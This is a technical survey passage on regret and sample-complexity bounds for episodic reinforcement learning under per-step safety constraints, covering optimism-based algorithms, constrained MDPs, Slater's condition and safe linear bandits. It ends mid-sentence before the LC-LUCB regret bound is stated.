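# Regret and sample complexity in episodic reinforcement learning with a safety constraint on every step

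## Learning in episodes and what it means to be safe at every step

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner acts, observes the result, receives a reward, and uses that experience to act better. In the episodic version, the learner acts in episodes of fixed length, and the environment resets after each one. The classical theory measures how much reward the learner misses out on before it acts well. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost that represents danger or damage. In the strictest version, this cost must stay below a limit at every step, including early on, when the learner knows very little.

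*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, which must follow traffic rules at every moment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses a robot that must not hit a wall or fall into a pool of water. A constraint on average safety is not enough for this robot, because it could satisfy the constraint and still fall into the pool.

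### Episodes, policies and values

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps, a length called the horizon. At step h the learner sees the current state s_h, picks an action a_h, receives a reward r_h(s_h, a_h) between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s' with probability P_h(s' | s_h, a_h). Nothing earlier in the episode affects these probabilities. The learner plays K episodes, so it takes T = HK steps in all.

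The subscript h on P_h means that transitions may differ from step to step. Data from step 3 are then of no use for estimating the transitions at step 4, so the learner in effect has to learn H separate sets of transition probabilities.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. Its value V_h^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end, starting in state s. The action-value Q_h^π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. The Bellman equations link the two:

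Q_h^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a) · V_{h+1}^π(s')

V_h^π(s) = Q_h^π(s, π_h(s)), with V_{H+1}^π = 0.

When the transitions and rewards are known, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from step H and choosing, in each state, the action with the largest Q. The learner does not know the transitions. Many papers assume it knows the rewards, which is a harmless simplification because the transitions are harder to learn.

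### Regret and optimism

Regret adds up what the learner loses by not playing the best policy from the start:

Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} ( V_1⋆(s_1^k) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1^k) )

Here π^k is the policy of episode k, s_1^k is its first state, and V⋆ is the value of the best policy, or of the best *safe* policy in the safe problem. A learner loses at most H per episode, so a regret bound of HK is trivial. A useful bound grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per episode tends towards zero as K grows.

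Most algorithms in this field get there by optimism: wherever the data leave room for doubt, the learner assumes the most favourable value that they still allow. If the assumption is right, it collects the reward. If it is wrong, it gathers data exactly where its knowledge was poor. The model case is UCBVI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017. Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transitions by counting, which gives P̂_h^k, and then runs the backward recursion with a bonus b added to the reward:

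Q_h^k(s, a) = min{ r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P̂_h^k(s' | s, a) · V_{h+1}^k(s') + b_h^k(s, a), H − h + 1 }

V_h^k(s) = max_a Q_h^k(s, a)

The learner then plays the action with the largest Q_h^k. The bonus is the width of a confidence interval. It is roughly √(Var · ℓ / N), plus a term that shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of past visits to (s, a) at step h, Var is the estimated variance of the next state's value, and ℓ is a logarithm of K/δ. Here δ is the accepted probability of failure.

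*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lays out the standard induction that explains why this works. At step H+1, both the estimated and the true values are zero. Suppose the estimate at step h+1 is at least the true optimal value in every state. Then the estimate at step h, computed from these inflated values plus a bonus that covers the error in P̂, is also at least the true optimal value. Repeating this back to step 1 gives V_1^k ≥ V_1⋆ with high probability, so the regret is at most the sum of V_1^k − V_1^{π^k}. Both terms concern the policy the learner played. They differ only by the bonuses and estimation errors along its trajectory, which shrink as visits accumulate.

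Adding up the bonuses gives the well-known regret rate of √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors. For one triple of step, state and action, the sum of √(Var/n) over visits n = 1, …, N is at most 2√(N · Var). There are HSA triples, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total of order √(HSA · ΣN·Var). The variances along an episode add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most H², so ΣN·Var is about H²K, which gives the stated rate. A bonus that uses H² in place of Var at every step gives √(SAH⁴K), which is larger by a factor of √H.

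### The rates without a safety constraint

These rates are the benchmark for everything that follows, since a safe algorithm with the same regret gives up no extra reward for its safety, at least in order of magnitude. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, state the lower bound for step-dependent transitions as Ω(min{√(SAH³K), HK}), crediting earlier work by Domingues and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues. No algorithm can achieve lower worst-case regret over MDPs of a given size, up to a constant factor.

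UCBVI matches the lower bound only when K is very large, because its regret bound has a second term of S²AH³ that dominates until about K = S³AH³. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 5 million episodes, whereas the lower bound takes its square-root form from about SAH = 500 episodes. Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement. Their version of MVP, an optimistic algorithm, achieves min{√(SAH³K), HK} for every K, up to logarithms. Zamir and colleagues then removed the logarithms from the leading term by letting the logarithm inside the bonus shrink as visits accumulate. Their algorithm is no longer strictly optimistic, and much of the proof shows that its estimates never fall far below the true values. Its expected regret is of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³(log K)², so the first term again dominates only when K is large.

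Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. It follows almost directly from regret. If the total regret over K episodes is √(SAH³K), the average loss per episode is √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε at K = SAH³/ε². Zhang and colleagues achieve this sample complexity, up to logarithms, for the whole range of ε, and it matches the lower bound. In the small example, where the maximum total reward is 10, reaching ε = 0.1 takes 5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, even without a safety constraint.

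The power of H in a regret bound depends on conventions, which can make comparisons misleading. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and Fazel (2026) prove a rate of √(SAK) for large K, which doesn't depend on H, but they assume that transitions are the same at every step and that the total reward per episode is at most 1. Dividing the rewards by H reduces √(SAH³K) to √(SAHK), and pooling the data from all steps removes the remaining √H. Some papers also write their bounds in terms of T, the number of steps. Since T = HK, H√(SAT) is the same rate as √(SAH³K), even though it looks smaller.

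### Linear models for large state spaces

A bound that grows with the number of states S is useless when the states are camera images or joint angles. The usual solution is to describe each situation by d numerical features and assume that the transitions are linear in them. Two such models recur in the literature on safe reinforcement learning.

In a *linear MDP* the features φ(s, a) describe a state and an action, and

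P_h(s' | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h(s')⟩

with known φ and unknown θ_h. The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the coordinatewise products. The model is convenient because it makes expected future values linear too. Multiply both sides by V(s') and add over s': the result is ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ for some vector w of d numbers, whatever V is. The learner never has to estimate θ_h, which may be an enormous object. It can estimate w by regression, using past features as inputs and the estimated values of the states that followed as targets. The confidence bonus becomes β√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Σ collects the features seen so far and β sets the width. The bonus is large in directions of feature space that the learner has rarely tried. When every state-action pair has its own coordinate, so that d = SA, the formula falls back to the familiar 1/√N.

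The first efficient algorithm for this model, LSVI-UCB by Jin and colleagues, has regret Õ(√(d³H⁴K)), and several of the safe algorithms are built on it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, lowered this to Õ(d√(H³K)) for large K by giving noisy observations less weight in the regression. Their bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms, and Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, still treat it as the worst-case standard. They also show that the same algorithm's regret grows only polylogarithmically in K when, in every state, the best action is better than every suboptimal one by a fixed margin.

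In a *linear mixture MDP* the features describe a state, an action and a next state together:

P_h(s' | s, a) = ⟨φ_h(s, a, s'), θ_h⟩

We can picture a linear mixture MDP as d known simulators of the world, mixed in unknown proportions. The unknown θ_h is now only a list of d numbers, with a separate list for each step in the definition that *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses. The drawback is that to predict the value of an action, the learner must sum φ_h(s, a, s')·V(s') over all next states, which can be infeasible in a large state space. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020) assume an oracle that computes or samples this sum, and prove upper and lower regret bounds of dH√T up to logarithms. In terms of the number of episodes K, this is again d√(H³K).

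### Three ways to score safety

Now add the cost. Each time the learner takes action a in state s at step h, it observes a random cost with mean c_h(s, a). The limit is τ. The per-step constraint requires

c_h(s_h, a_h) ≤ τ at every step h of the episode.

The papers formulate this differently. Xiong and colleagues make the cost depend only on the state. Wei and colleagues let mean costs range from −1 to 1 and set the limit at 0. Adding 1 and halving converts this to costs from 0 to 1 with τ = 0.5.

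The constraint applies to an action's mean cost, not to each observed cost. Suppose the limit τ is 0.5 and each observed cost is either 0 or 1. An action whose cost is 1 with probability 0.3 is safe because its mean is 0.3, even though about three in ten observations exceed the limit. An action with mean 0.6 violates the constraint every time the learner uses it, including the four times in ten when the observed cost is 0. "Safe at every step" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds in ordinary speech. The learner also cannot detect a violation from a single observation, so it has to estimate the mean from repeated trials, with a confidence interval like the one for rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 180 observations are enough to estimate a mean to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. Telling 0.6 from 0.5 takes roughly that many trials, and every trial of the action with mean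 0.6 violates the constraint by 0.1. An algorithm that is optimistic about costs uses the lower end of the interval and explores actions that might be unsafe, while a pessimistic one uses the upper end and avoids them.

There are three common ways to score a learner's record.

Under an **expected total cost** constraint, the learner must keep the expected sum of costs over an episode below a budget. Much of the literature on constrained MDPs uses this rule, which lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones. Where a paper also sums the net excess over the budget across many episodes, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

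**Cumulative positive violation.** This score counts every excess and credits no savings:

Viol(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} Σ_{h=1}^{H} ( c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) − τ )₊

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

**Zero violation** means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) ≤ τ holds at every step of all K episodes, including during learning. To guarantee this, the learner must start with a known safe behavior.

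Wei and colleagues show how much net and positive violation can differ. Suppose each episode has one step, the limit is 0, and the cost is −1 in odd episodes and +1 in even ones. After 100 episodes the costs sum to 0, so the net violation is 0, but half the episodes broke the rule and the cumulative positive violation is 50. Costs can also cancel within an episode. If H = 100 and the cost alternates between −1 and +1 from step to step, the learner meets a total budget of 0 in every episode but breaks the per-step rule 50 times.

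Positive violation also has weaknesses as a measure of safety. A typical bound grows like √K, so a hundredfold increase in episodes allows ten times the total violation. The average per episode falls towards zero, but violations can continue indefinitely under such a bound. The measure also depends on the size of each violation, so ten steps at 0.05 over the limit count as much as one step at 0.5 over. A bound on Viol(K) limits the *number* of unsafe steps only if every unsafe action exceeds τ by at least some fixed amount Δ_c, the cost gap. There can then be at most Viol(K)/Δ_c unsafe steps.

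Regret is measured against the best safe policy. An unsafe policy may earn more reward than this benchmark, so a learner that violates the constraint can have negative regret. If an algorithm permits violations, its regret bound therefore means little without its violation bound. This problem does not arise under zero violation, because no policy that is safe at every step can beat the benchmark.

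### The safe subgraph

An action can be harmless in itself and still lead somewhere with no safe way on. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, define safety so as to rule out such actions. (CMDP stands for constrained MDP.) They work backwards from the end of the episode. Write Safe_h for the set of safe states at step h and Act_h(s) for the safe actions in state s:

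Safe_{H+1} = all states

Act_h(s) = { a : c_h(s, a) ≤ τ, and every s' with P_h(s' | s, a) > 0 lies in Safe_{h+1} }

Safe_h = { s : Act_h(s) is not empty }

The safe states and safe actions, with the transitions between them, form the *safe subgraph*. A state outside Safe_h is a dead-end state, where every action breaks the constraint now or risks breaking it later. Xiong and colleagues use a version of this recursion for costs that depend only on the state. The problem has a solution exactly when the first state of the episode is safe.

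The smallest interesting case has two steps. Let H = 2 and τ = 0.5. The first step offers actions a and b, both with cost 0. Action a always leads to a good state, where every action has cost 0. Action b leads to the good state with probability 0.99 and to a trap, where both actions have cost 1, with probability 0.01.

We work backward from step 2. In the good state, every action costs less than 0.5 and the episode ends afterwards, so the state is safe. In the trap, no action meets the limit, so Act_2 is empty and the trap is a dead-end state. At step 1, actions a and b both cost 0. Action a is safe because it can lead only to the good state, but b is unsafe because it can lead to the trap. Action a is therefore the only safe action at the start, and every safe policy plays it there.

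The previous section's scores differ greatly for b. Its expected total cost is 0.01 per episode, far below a budget of, say, 1, so b is acceptable under a limit on expected total cost. Its positive violation is 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 0.5 in the remaining one, an average of 0.005. If b gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards, including a's, are 0, a learner that always plays b has a regret of −1 per episode, and its violation builds up so slowly that one might not notice it for a long time.

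The definition averages over noise in the cost but takes the worst case over transitions, however rare. If we remove the trap, make b always lead to the good state, and let b's own cost be 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the learner faces the same odds of the same cost as before. But b now has a mean cost of 0.01 and counts as safe. Whether the constraint forbids a rare disaster therefore depends on whether the model represents it as a state or as noise, a choice the modeler may make without intending this effect.

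When the model is known, all this takes little computation. The recursion checks each step, state, action and possible successor once, which is at most HS²A checks, or 5 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps. Ordinary dynamic programming over the remaining actions then finds the best safe policy with a similar amount of computation. Wei and colleagues warn that dynamic programming may be computationally heavy, but their setting allows infinitely many states.

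The recursion depends on which transitions are possible, but a learner sees only the ones that have happened. After 100 trials of b, there is still a 37 percent chance that the trap has not appeared, and it takes about 300 trials to bring this below 5 percent. The learner discovers the trap only by entering it, and then no available action meets the limit. No finite number of good outcomes can prove that the probability of a trap is zero, so an algorithm can use b and still guarantee zero violation only under an assumption that rules out bad successors of b.

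## Why a limit on expected total cost does not protect each step

In its classical form, the constrained MDP sets a budget B for the expected total cost of an episode:

maximize V_r^π subject to V_c^π ≤ B

Under policy π, V_r^π is the expected sum of rewards over an episode, and V_c^π is the expected sum of costs. A budget on V_c^π suits harms that accumulate. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) mentions the average power that a wireless system radiates. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a drone, which can briefly draw a lot of energy as long as it does not drain its battery.

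No choice of B makes the budget equivalent to a per-step limit. With ten steps and τ = 0.5, a policy with cost 0.4 at every step is safe, but its total cost is 4, so B must be at least 4 to allow it. The same budget allows a policy with cost 1 at four steps and 0 at the other six. Lowering B below 4 rules out the safe policy, but B must be below 0.01 to rule out action b in the trap example, because its disaster is so rare that its expected total cost is 0.01.

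The best policy under a budget may even violate the per-step limit by design. Suppose an episode has one step and the budget B is 0.5. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and an idle action has reward 0 and cost 0. The best policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, so its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5. A deterministic policy either exceeds the budget or gets no reward. If the per-step limit τ is also 0.5, the best policy violates it in half of all episodes on average.

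Whether the risky action is acceptable in one state also depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in the others. The learner therefore can't choose the action in each state separately, and ordinary dynamic programming fails. The per-step limit doesn't link the states this way, so a backward recursion was enough to find the safe subgraph.

### Visit frequencies and prices

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use both of the standard ways around this difficulty. One is a linear program over visit frequencies. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Reward and cost are both linear in q:

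V_r^π = Σ_{h,s,a} q_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a) and V_c^π = Σ_{h,s,a} q_h(s, a) · c_h(s, a)

The frequencies can't be negative, they must match the starting state at step 1, and the probability of being in a state must equal the probability that flows into it:

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s',a'} P_{h−1}(s | s', a') · q_{h−1}(s', a')

The budget adds one linear inequality. The solution gives the policy π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_{a'} q_h(s, a'), which may be random. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the program has 50,000 unknowns. If the learner doesn't know the transitions, it can also optimize over all transitions that are plausible given its data. Efroni and colleagues do this in their algorithm OptCMDP, whose program has S²AH unknowns, or 5 million in the same example.

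The alternative is to put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost:

min_{λ≥0} max_π { V_r^π − λ(V_c^π − B) }

A Lagrange multiplier λ weights the cost against the reward. For a fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which dynamic programming solves. The learner then raises λ when the expected total cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Algorithms that adjust the policy and λ together are called primal-dual.

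In the coin-flip example, the correct Lagrange multiplier is 1, at which both actions have value 0. With a smaller multiplier the learner always takes the risky action, and with a larger one it never does. A primal-dual learner can therefore alternate between exceeding the limit and staying below it, and meet the limit only on average over many episodes. Efroni and colleagues' guarantees differ accordingly. For OptCMDP, they bound the sum over episodes of the positive excesses over the limit. For their two multiplier-based algorithms, they could bound only the signed sum, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it.

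### Slater's condition and its margin

Many results need the budget to leave some room. Slater's condition requires that some policy π̄ has an expected total cost of at most B − ξ, for a margin ξ > 0. A margin limits how high the price can go. Let λ⋆ be the optimal price and V_r⋆ the best reward within the budget. At price λ⋆ no policy scores more than V_r⋆, and π̄ scores at least V_r^π̄ + λ⋆ξ. Therefore

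λ⋆ ≤ (V_r⋆ − V_r^π̄) / ξ ≤ H / ξ

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses this bound and describes the resulting factor of 1/ξ in regret and violation as the standard penalty of primal-dual analyses. When the margin is small, this penalty may be large, and a small error about cost becomes a large error in the trade-off between cost and reward.

It also matters whether the learner knows a policy with a margin or only that one exists. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes the margin of the policy known at the start from the largest margin any policy achieves. The first is never larger than the second and can be much smaller. An algorithm that must respect the budget from the first episode needs a known policy, and ξ is that policy's margin in the bounds for such algorithms below.

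### What a learner can guarantee under a budget

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that a learner with such a policy can keep every episode within the budget, with high probability, and still have regret of order √K. Their algorithm OptPess-LP is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It plays the known policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost has fallen to halfway between the true cost and the budget. From then on it solves a linear program over the policies that look affordable. The regret bound is

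Õ( H³√(S³AK) / ξ + H⁵S³A / ξ² ) for ξ ≤ 1.

The √K/ξ term comes from the pessimism of the cost estimates. Suppose they overstate costs by w. The best policy may use the whole budget B, in which case its estimated cost exceeds B. A mixture that follows the known policy with probability p, and the best policy otherwise, has a true expected cost of at most B − pξ. Its estimated cost is within budget once pξ ≥ w, so p = w/ξ is enough, and the mixture gives up at most H·w/ξ of reward. The learner never has to compute this mixture, whose existence is enough to show that some policy with an estimated cost within budget is nearly as good as the best one. The errors w shrink with experience and add up to order √K, which gives the factor √K/ξ. The 1/ξ² term comes from the opening phase, because estimating a cost to within ξ/2 takes on the order of 1/ξ² trials.

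Liu and colleagues also have a primal-dual version for a learner that is told a margin exists but is not given a policy that achieves it. Its total violation stays below a constant independent of K, but this total is a signed sum over episodes, so episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it.

DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, reduces the leading term of OptPess-LP's regret bound by a factor of √S. It keeps OptPess-LP's mix of optimism and pessimism and adds optimism about the transitions. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it kept choosing the known policy for long stretches. Its regret grew linearly during those stretches, so the √K rate, though correct, took many episodes to appear.

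These algorithms solve linear programs whose size grows with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues removed that obstacle for linear MDPs. Their learner draws actions at random, with a preference for high values of an optimistic reward estimate plus λ times a pessimistic safety estimate. Before each episode it searches by repeated halving for a small λ at which the pessimistic estimate still meets the constraint. If even the largest permitted λ fails, it plays the known safe policy. With high probability every episode meets the constraint on the expected total, and the regret is

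Õ( √(d⁵H⁸K) / ξ ) plus a term of order 1/ξ².

The 1/ξ² term can be large. The bound on the number of episodes spent on the known policy is of order d³H⁴/ξ², which is 125 million for d = 5, H = 10 and ξ = 0.1, before constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, and the algorithm may do much better in practice. As of 2025, it was still an open question whether the factor 1/ξ has to multiply √K. The lower bound that Kitamura and colleagues cite for the one-step problem is max{√(AK), 1/ξ²}, where ξ appears only in the term that doesn't grow with K.

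Another line of work allows some violation and does not need the known policy. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a primal-dual method whose positive excesses, summed over K episodes, grow only like √K. Its multiplier on the constraint jumps between zero and a value proportional to 1/ξ, so the method still relies on Slater's condition. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition. Its algorithm, OMDPD, keeps a running total of positive excesses, which can never fall, and penalizes further excess by an amount that grows exponentially in that total. Regret and violation are both Õ(√K), even if an adversary changes the costs from episode to episode, provided the learner sees the full table of costs after each episode.

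OMDPD's violation bound rules out cancellation between episodes, but not within an episode. For each episode, Zhu and colleagues take the positive part of the expected total cost minus the budget. Costs range from −1 to 1 and the budget is 0, so the alternating costs of the earlier example count as no violation. They tested the method on a random problem with five states, three actions and five steps. The violation curve flattened over 3,000 episodes, but it was also based on episode totals.

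### Turning the per-step limit into a budget

Kitamura and colleagues describe per-step constraints as a special case of constraints on whole episodes. In a formal sense they are right. Replace the cost by its excess over the limit,

c̃_h(s, a) = (c_h(s, a) − τ)₊

and set the budget for the expected total of c̃ to 0. The excess is never negative, so nothing can cancel, and the expected total is 0 exactly when the policy has no chance of reaching a step with cost above τ. This handles the trap too, since action b's average excess of 0.005 is above 0. The new problem has the same safe policies as the old one, and the same best policy.

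But when costs can't be negative, no policy can have an expected total cost below a budget of 0. The margin ξ is therefore 0, so Slater's condition fails and none of the bounds above with ξ in the denominator apply. In the trap example, b has a reward of 1, so the Lagrange multiplier must be at least 1/0.005 = 200 to deter the learner from choosing b. If the trap had probability p, the multiplier would have to be at least 2/p, so a learner that doesn't know p has no upper bound on the multiplier it needs.

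The failure comes from the reformulation. Safe actions may well have slack under τ, but taking the positive part removes it, since costs of 0.1 and 0.5 both become 0. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems without Slater's condition in which no method that learns from stored data can ensure zero violation. That construction concerns general budgets. A per-step problem can still have slack in its original costs, and an algorithm that works with those costs can use it.

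An obvious repair is to relax the budget from 0 to a small ε > 0. Now a policy with no excess beats the budget by ε, and no policy beats it by more, so ξ ≤ ε. We can calculate what this costs. Give the learner a policy known to have no excess, and apply an algorithm with regret of order √K/ξ + 1/ξ² that respects the relaxed budget in every episode. The best policy under the relaxed budget earns at least as much as the best safe policy, so the regret bound carries over. Ignoring everything except K and ε:

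Regret ≲ √K/ε + 1/ε²

Violation ≲ εK

The second line holds because each episode may now have an expected excess of ε. A smaller ε reduces the violation and raises the regret. The two bounds balance at ε = K^(−1/4), where √K/ε and εK both equal K^(3/4). At this ε, 1/ε² is only √K.

Xiong and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues do better by treating the per-step limit directly, achieving √K bounds on both regret and violation without a known safe policy. At a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(3/4) is about 31,600. Ignoring constants, bringing the average violation per episode down to 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes at the √K rate and 100 million at the K^(3/4) rate. The reduction also starts with a policy that never breaks the limit, but its final guarantee still allows violations.

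The exponent 3/4 also appears in work on budgets. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lists the earlier regret bound as min{√K/ξ², K^(3/4)}, so the older method's bound was also K^(3/4) when the margin ξ was small. The 2025 algorithm achieves √K regret and √K positive violation without any margin, at least when the costs follow a fixed distribution. The K^(3/4) rate therefore comes from applying the reduction to bounds that contain 1/ξ, and is not a limit on what is possible.

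OptCMDP and OMDPD don't need a margin either, so a budget of 0 does not void their bounds. With c̃ as the cost, their violation measure becomes the expected total of per-step excesses, which is close to what the per-step problem asks for. What stands in the way is noise. The learner sees only a random cost C with mean c, and the natural thing to feed the algorithm is (C − τ)₊. Its average is too high, because

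E[(C − τ)₊] ≥ (E[C] − τ)₊

The safe action in the earlier example costs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, with τ = 0.5. Its true excess is 0, but its observed excess is 0.5 in three trials out of ten on average, so with more data the learner's estimate converges to 0.15 instead of 0. An action that always costs 0.55 is unsafe, yet its observed excess is 0.05, so the learner would rank it as the safer of the two. If every action is noisy in this way, no policy meets a budget of 0 on observed excess, and the problem appears to have no solution.

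The learner can avoid this problem by averaging the observed costs first and taking the positive part afterwards. If the estimate ĉ is within β of the true mean, then (ĉ − β − τ)₊ is never above the true excess and at most 2β below it. OptCMDP already uses cost estimates with this kind of error, so its √K bounds should still hold with this one. But a learner that does this is already estimating each action's mean cost and comparing it with τ. A budget of 0 also leaves no excess to divide among the states, so the constraint applies to each state separately. The linear program with its S²AH unknowns is then unnecessary, and a backward recursion can replace it.

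## One decision at a time: safe linear bandits

When H = 1, each episode is a single decision, so no action can lead to a trap. The learner still has to find out which actions are safe without taking unsafe ones. Researchers call this problem a *safe linear bandit* and each episode a round.

An action is a vector x of d known features. Its reward has mean ⟨x, θ⟩ and its cost has mean ⟨x, μ⟩. The learner knows neither θ nor μ, but after each round it sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost for the action it chose. Zero violation means keeping ⟨x, μ⟩ ≤ τ in every round. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, give the example of a drug trial, where x lists the doses in a cocktail of d drugs, the reward is the cocktail's efficacy, and the cost is the drop in, say, a liver-function score. Because the mean reward and mean cost are linear in the doses,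 the results for one cocktail help predict those for another.

### Why the learner needs a known safe action

Suppose the available actions are (1 − s, s) for s between 0 and 1, and the limit τ is 0.4. In one problem μ = (0, 1), so the cost is s and the safe actions are those with s ≤ 0.4. In another μ = (1, 0), so the cost is 1 − s and the safe actions are those with s ≥ 0.6. Each problem has many safe actions, but no action is safe in both.

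The learner has no data before the first round, so its first choice has the same distribution in both problems. Every action breaks the limit in at least one of them, so in one of the two problems the first choice breaks the limit with probability at least 1/2. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation with high probability.

A known safe action x₀, with cost c₀ below τ, removes this obstacle. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, assume one for this reason. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), which studies constraints that change slowly over time, does the same.

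One safe action is not enough if the others have unrelated costs, like the arms of separate slot machines. Playing the safe arm then teaches the learner nothing about the rest, and it can never risk trying them. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume that the action set is star-convex around x₀, meaning that it contains the whole line from x₀ to every other action. (NCS-LSVI, a later algorithm, deals with sets where part of the line is missing.)

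The line lets the learner start exploring before it has any data. The point a fraction α of the way from x₀ to x has mean cost

(1 − α)c₀ + α⟨x, μ⟩

If costs never exceed 1, this point is safe whenever α ≤ (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀). With τ = 0.5 and c₀ = 0, the learner can go halfway towards any action, but with c₀ = 0.45 it can go only one eleventh of the way. A smaller α also makes the cost of x harder to estimate, because the learner must subtract the known part and divide by α, which multiplies the noise by 1/α. Matching the accuracy of playing x directly therefore takes 4 times as many observations in the first case and 121 times as many in the second.

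### How slack limits progress

The difference τ − c₀ is the safety slack. To see how it affects regret, let x⋆ be the best safe action and suppose the learner estimates its cost to within w. The true cost is at most τ, so the estimate is at most τ + w, and the upper end of the confidence interval is at most τ + 2w. Because the upper end can exceed τ, the learner may have to treat x⋆ as unsafe.

It can still play a point on the line from x₀ to x⋆, which corresponds to the mixed policy in the argument for OptPess-LP. Since it knows c₀ exactly, its only uncertainty is about the part of the cost that comes from x⋆, which it scales by α. The pessimistic cost estimate at that point is at most

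(1 − α)c₀ + α(τ + 2w)

and this is no more than τ as long as

α ≤ (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2w)

The learner can certify any such point as safe. With w = 0.05, α can be as large as 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 when the slack is 0.5, but only 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 when the slack is 0.05.

If x⋆ and x₀ have mean rewards r⋆ and r₀, the point at α earns (1 − α)(r⋆ − r₀) less than x⋆. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this loss is at most 1 − α, which is less than 2w/(τ − c₀). In the two examples, the loss is at most 0.17 and 0.67. The simpler bound gives 0.2 and 2, and the 2 is useless because no action can lose more than 1. The loss shrinks in proportion to w, but when the slack is small, w must be very small before the learner gets close to x⋆.

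### Why the reward bonus has to grow

The learner doesn't know which action is x⋆, so it can't choose the right line and follow it. LC-LUCB, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, uses optimism instead. In each round it collects all actions whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and plays the one with the largest optimistic reward.

Ordinary optimism is not enough here because x⋆ may lie outside the certified set, and the chosen action's optimistic reward is guaranteed to be at least r⋆ only when x⋆ is available. If the bonus covers only the estimation error, the learner may settle on another certified action and never collect the data needed to certify x⋆.

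Pacchiano and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the reward bonus by a factor b while leaving the cost interval at its ordinary width. At the point a fraction α along the line to x⋆, the width of the cost interval is αw. The width for the reward is at least as large, because the learner estimates both from the same actions and has an exactly known part only for the cost. The reward estimate may be one width too low, which leaves b − 1 widths to make up for the lost reward:

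optimistic reward ≥ r⋆ − (1 − α)(r⋆ − r₀) + (b − 1)αw

The right-hand side is at least r⋆ if (b − 1)αw ≥ (1 − α)(r⋆ − r₀). At the largest α derived above, (1 − α)/α = 2w/(τ − c₀). Substituting this makes w cancel, and the condition becomes

b ≥ 1 + 2(r⋆ − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

The same multiplier therefore works in every round. Since r⋆ is at most 1, LC-LUCB uses b = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). If r₀ = 0, b is 5 when the slack τ − c₀ is 0.5 and 41 when it is 0.05.

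The larger bonus also raises regret. With optimism restored, the regret in a round is again at most the chosen action's optimistic reward minus its true reward, and this difference is at most b + 1 widths. With a single feature, the widths add up to order √K over K rounds, as UCBVI's bonuses do for a single state and action.

With d features, the width is β√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), as in the linear models above. Playing an action adds to Σ in its direction and narrows the interval there for the next time. Because of this, the squares xᵀΣ⁻¹x add up to only about d log K over K rounds, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of their square roots by about √(dK log K). The factor β is of order √d. Together these give the regret bound for LC-LUCB:

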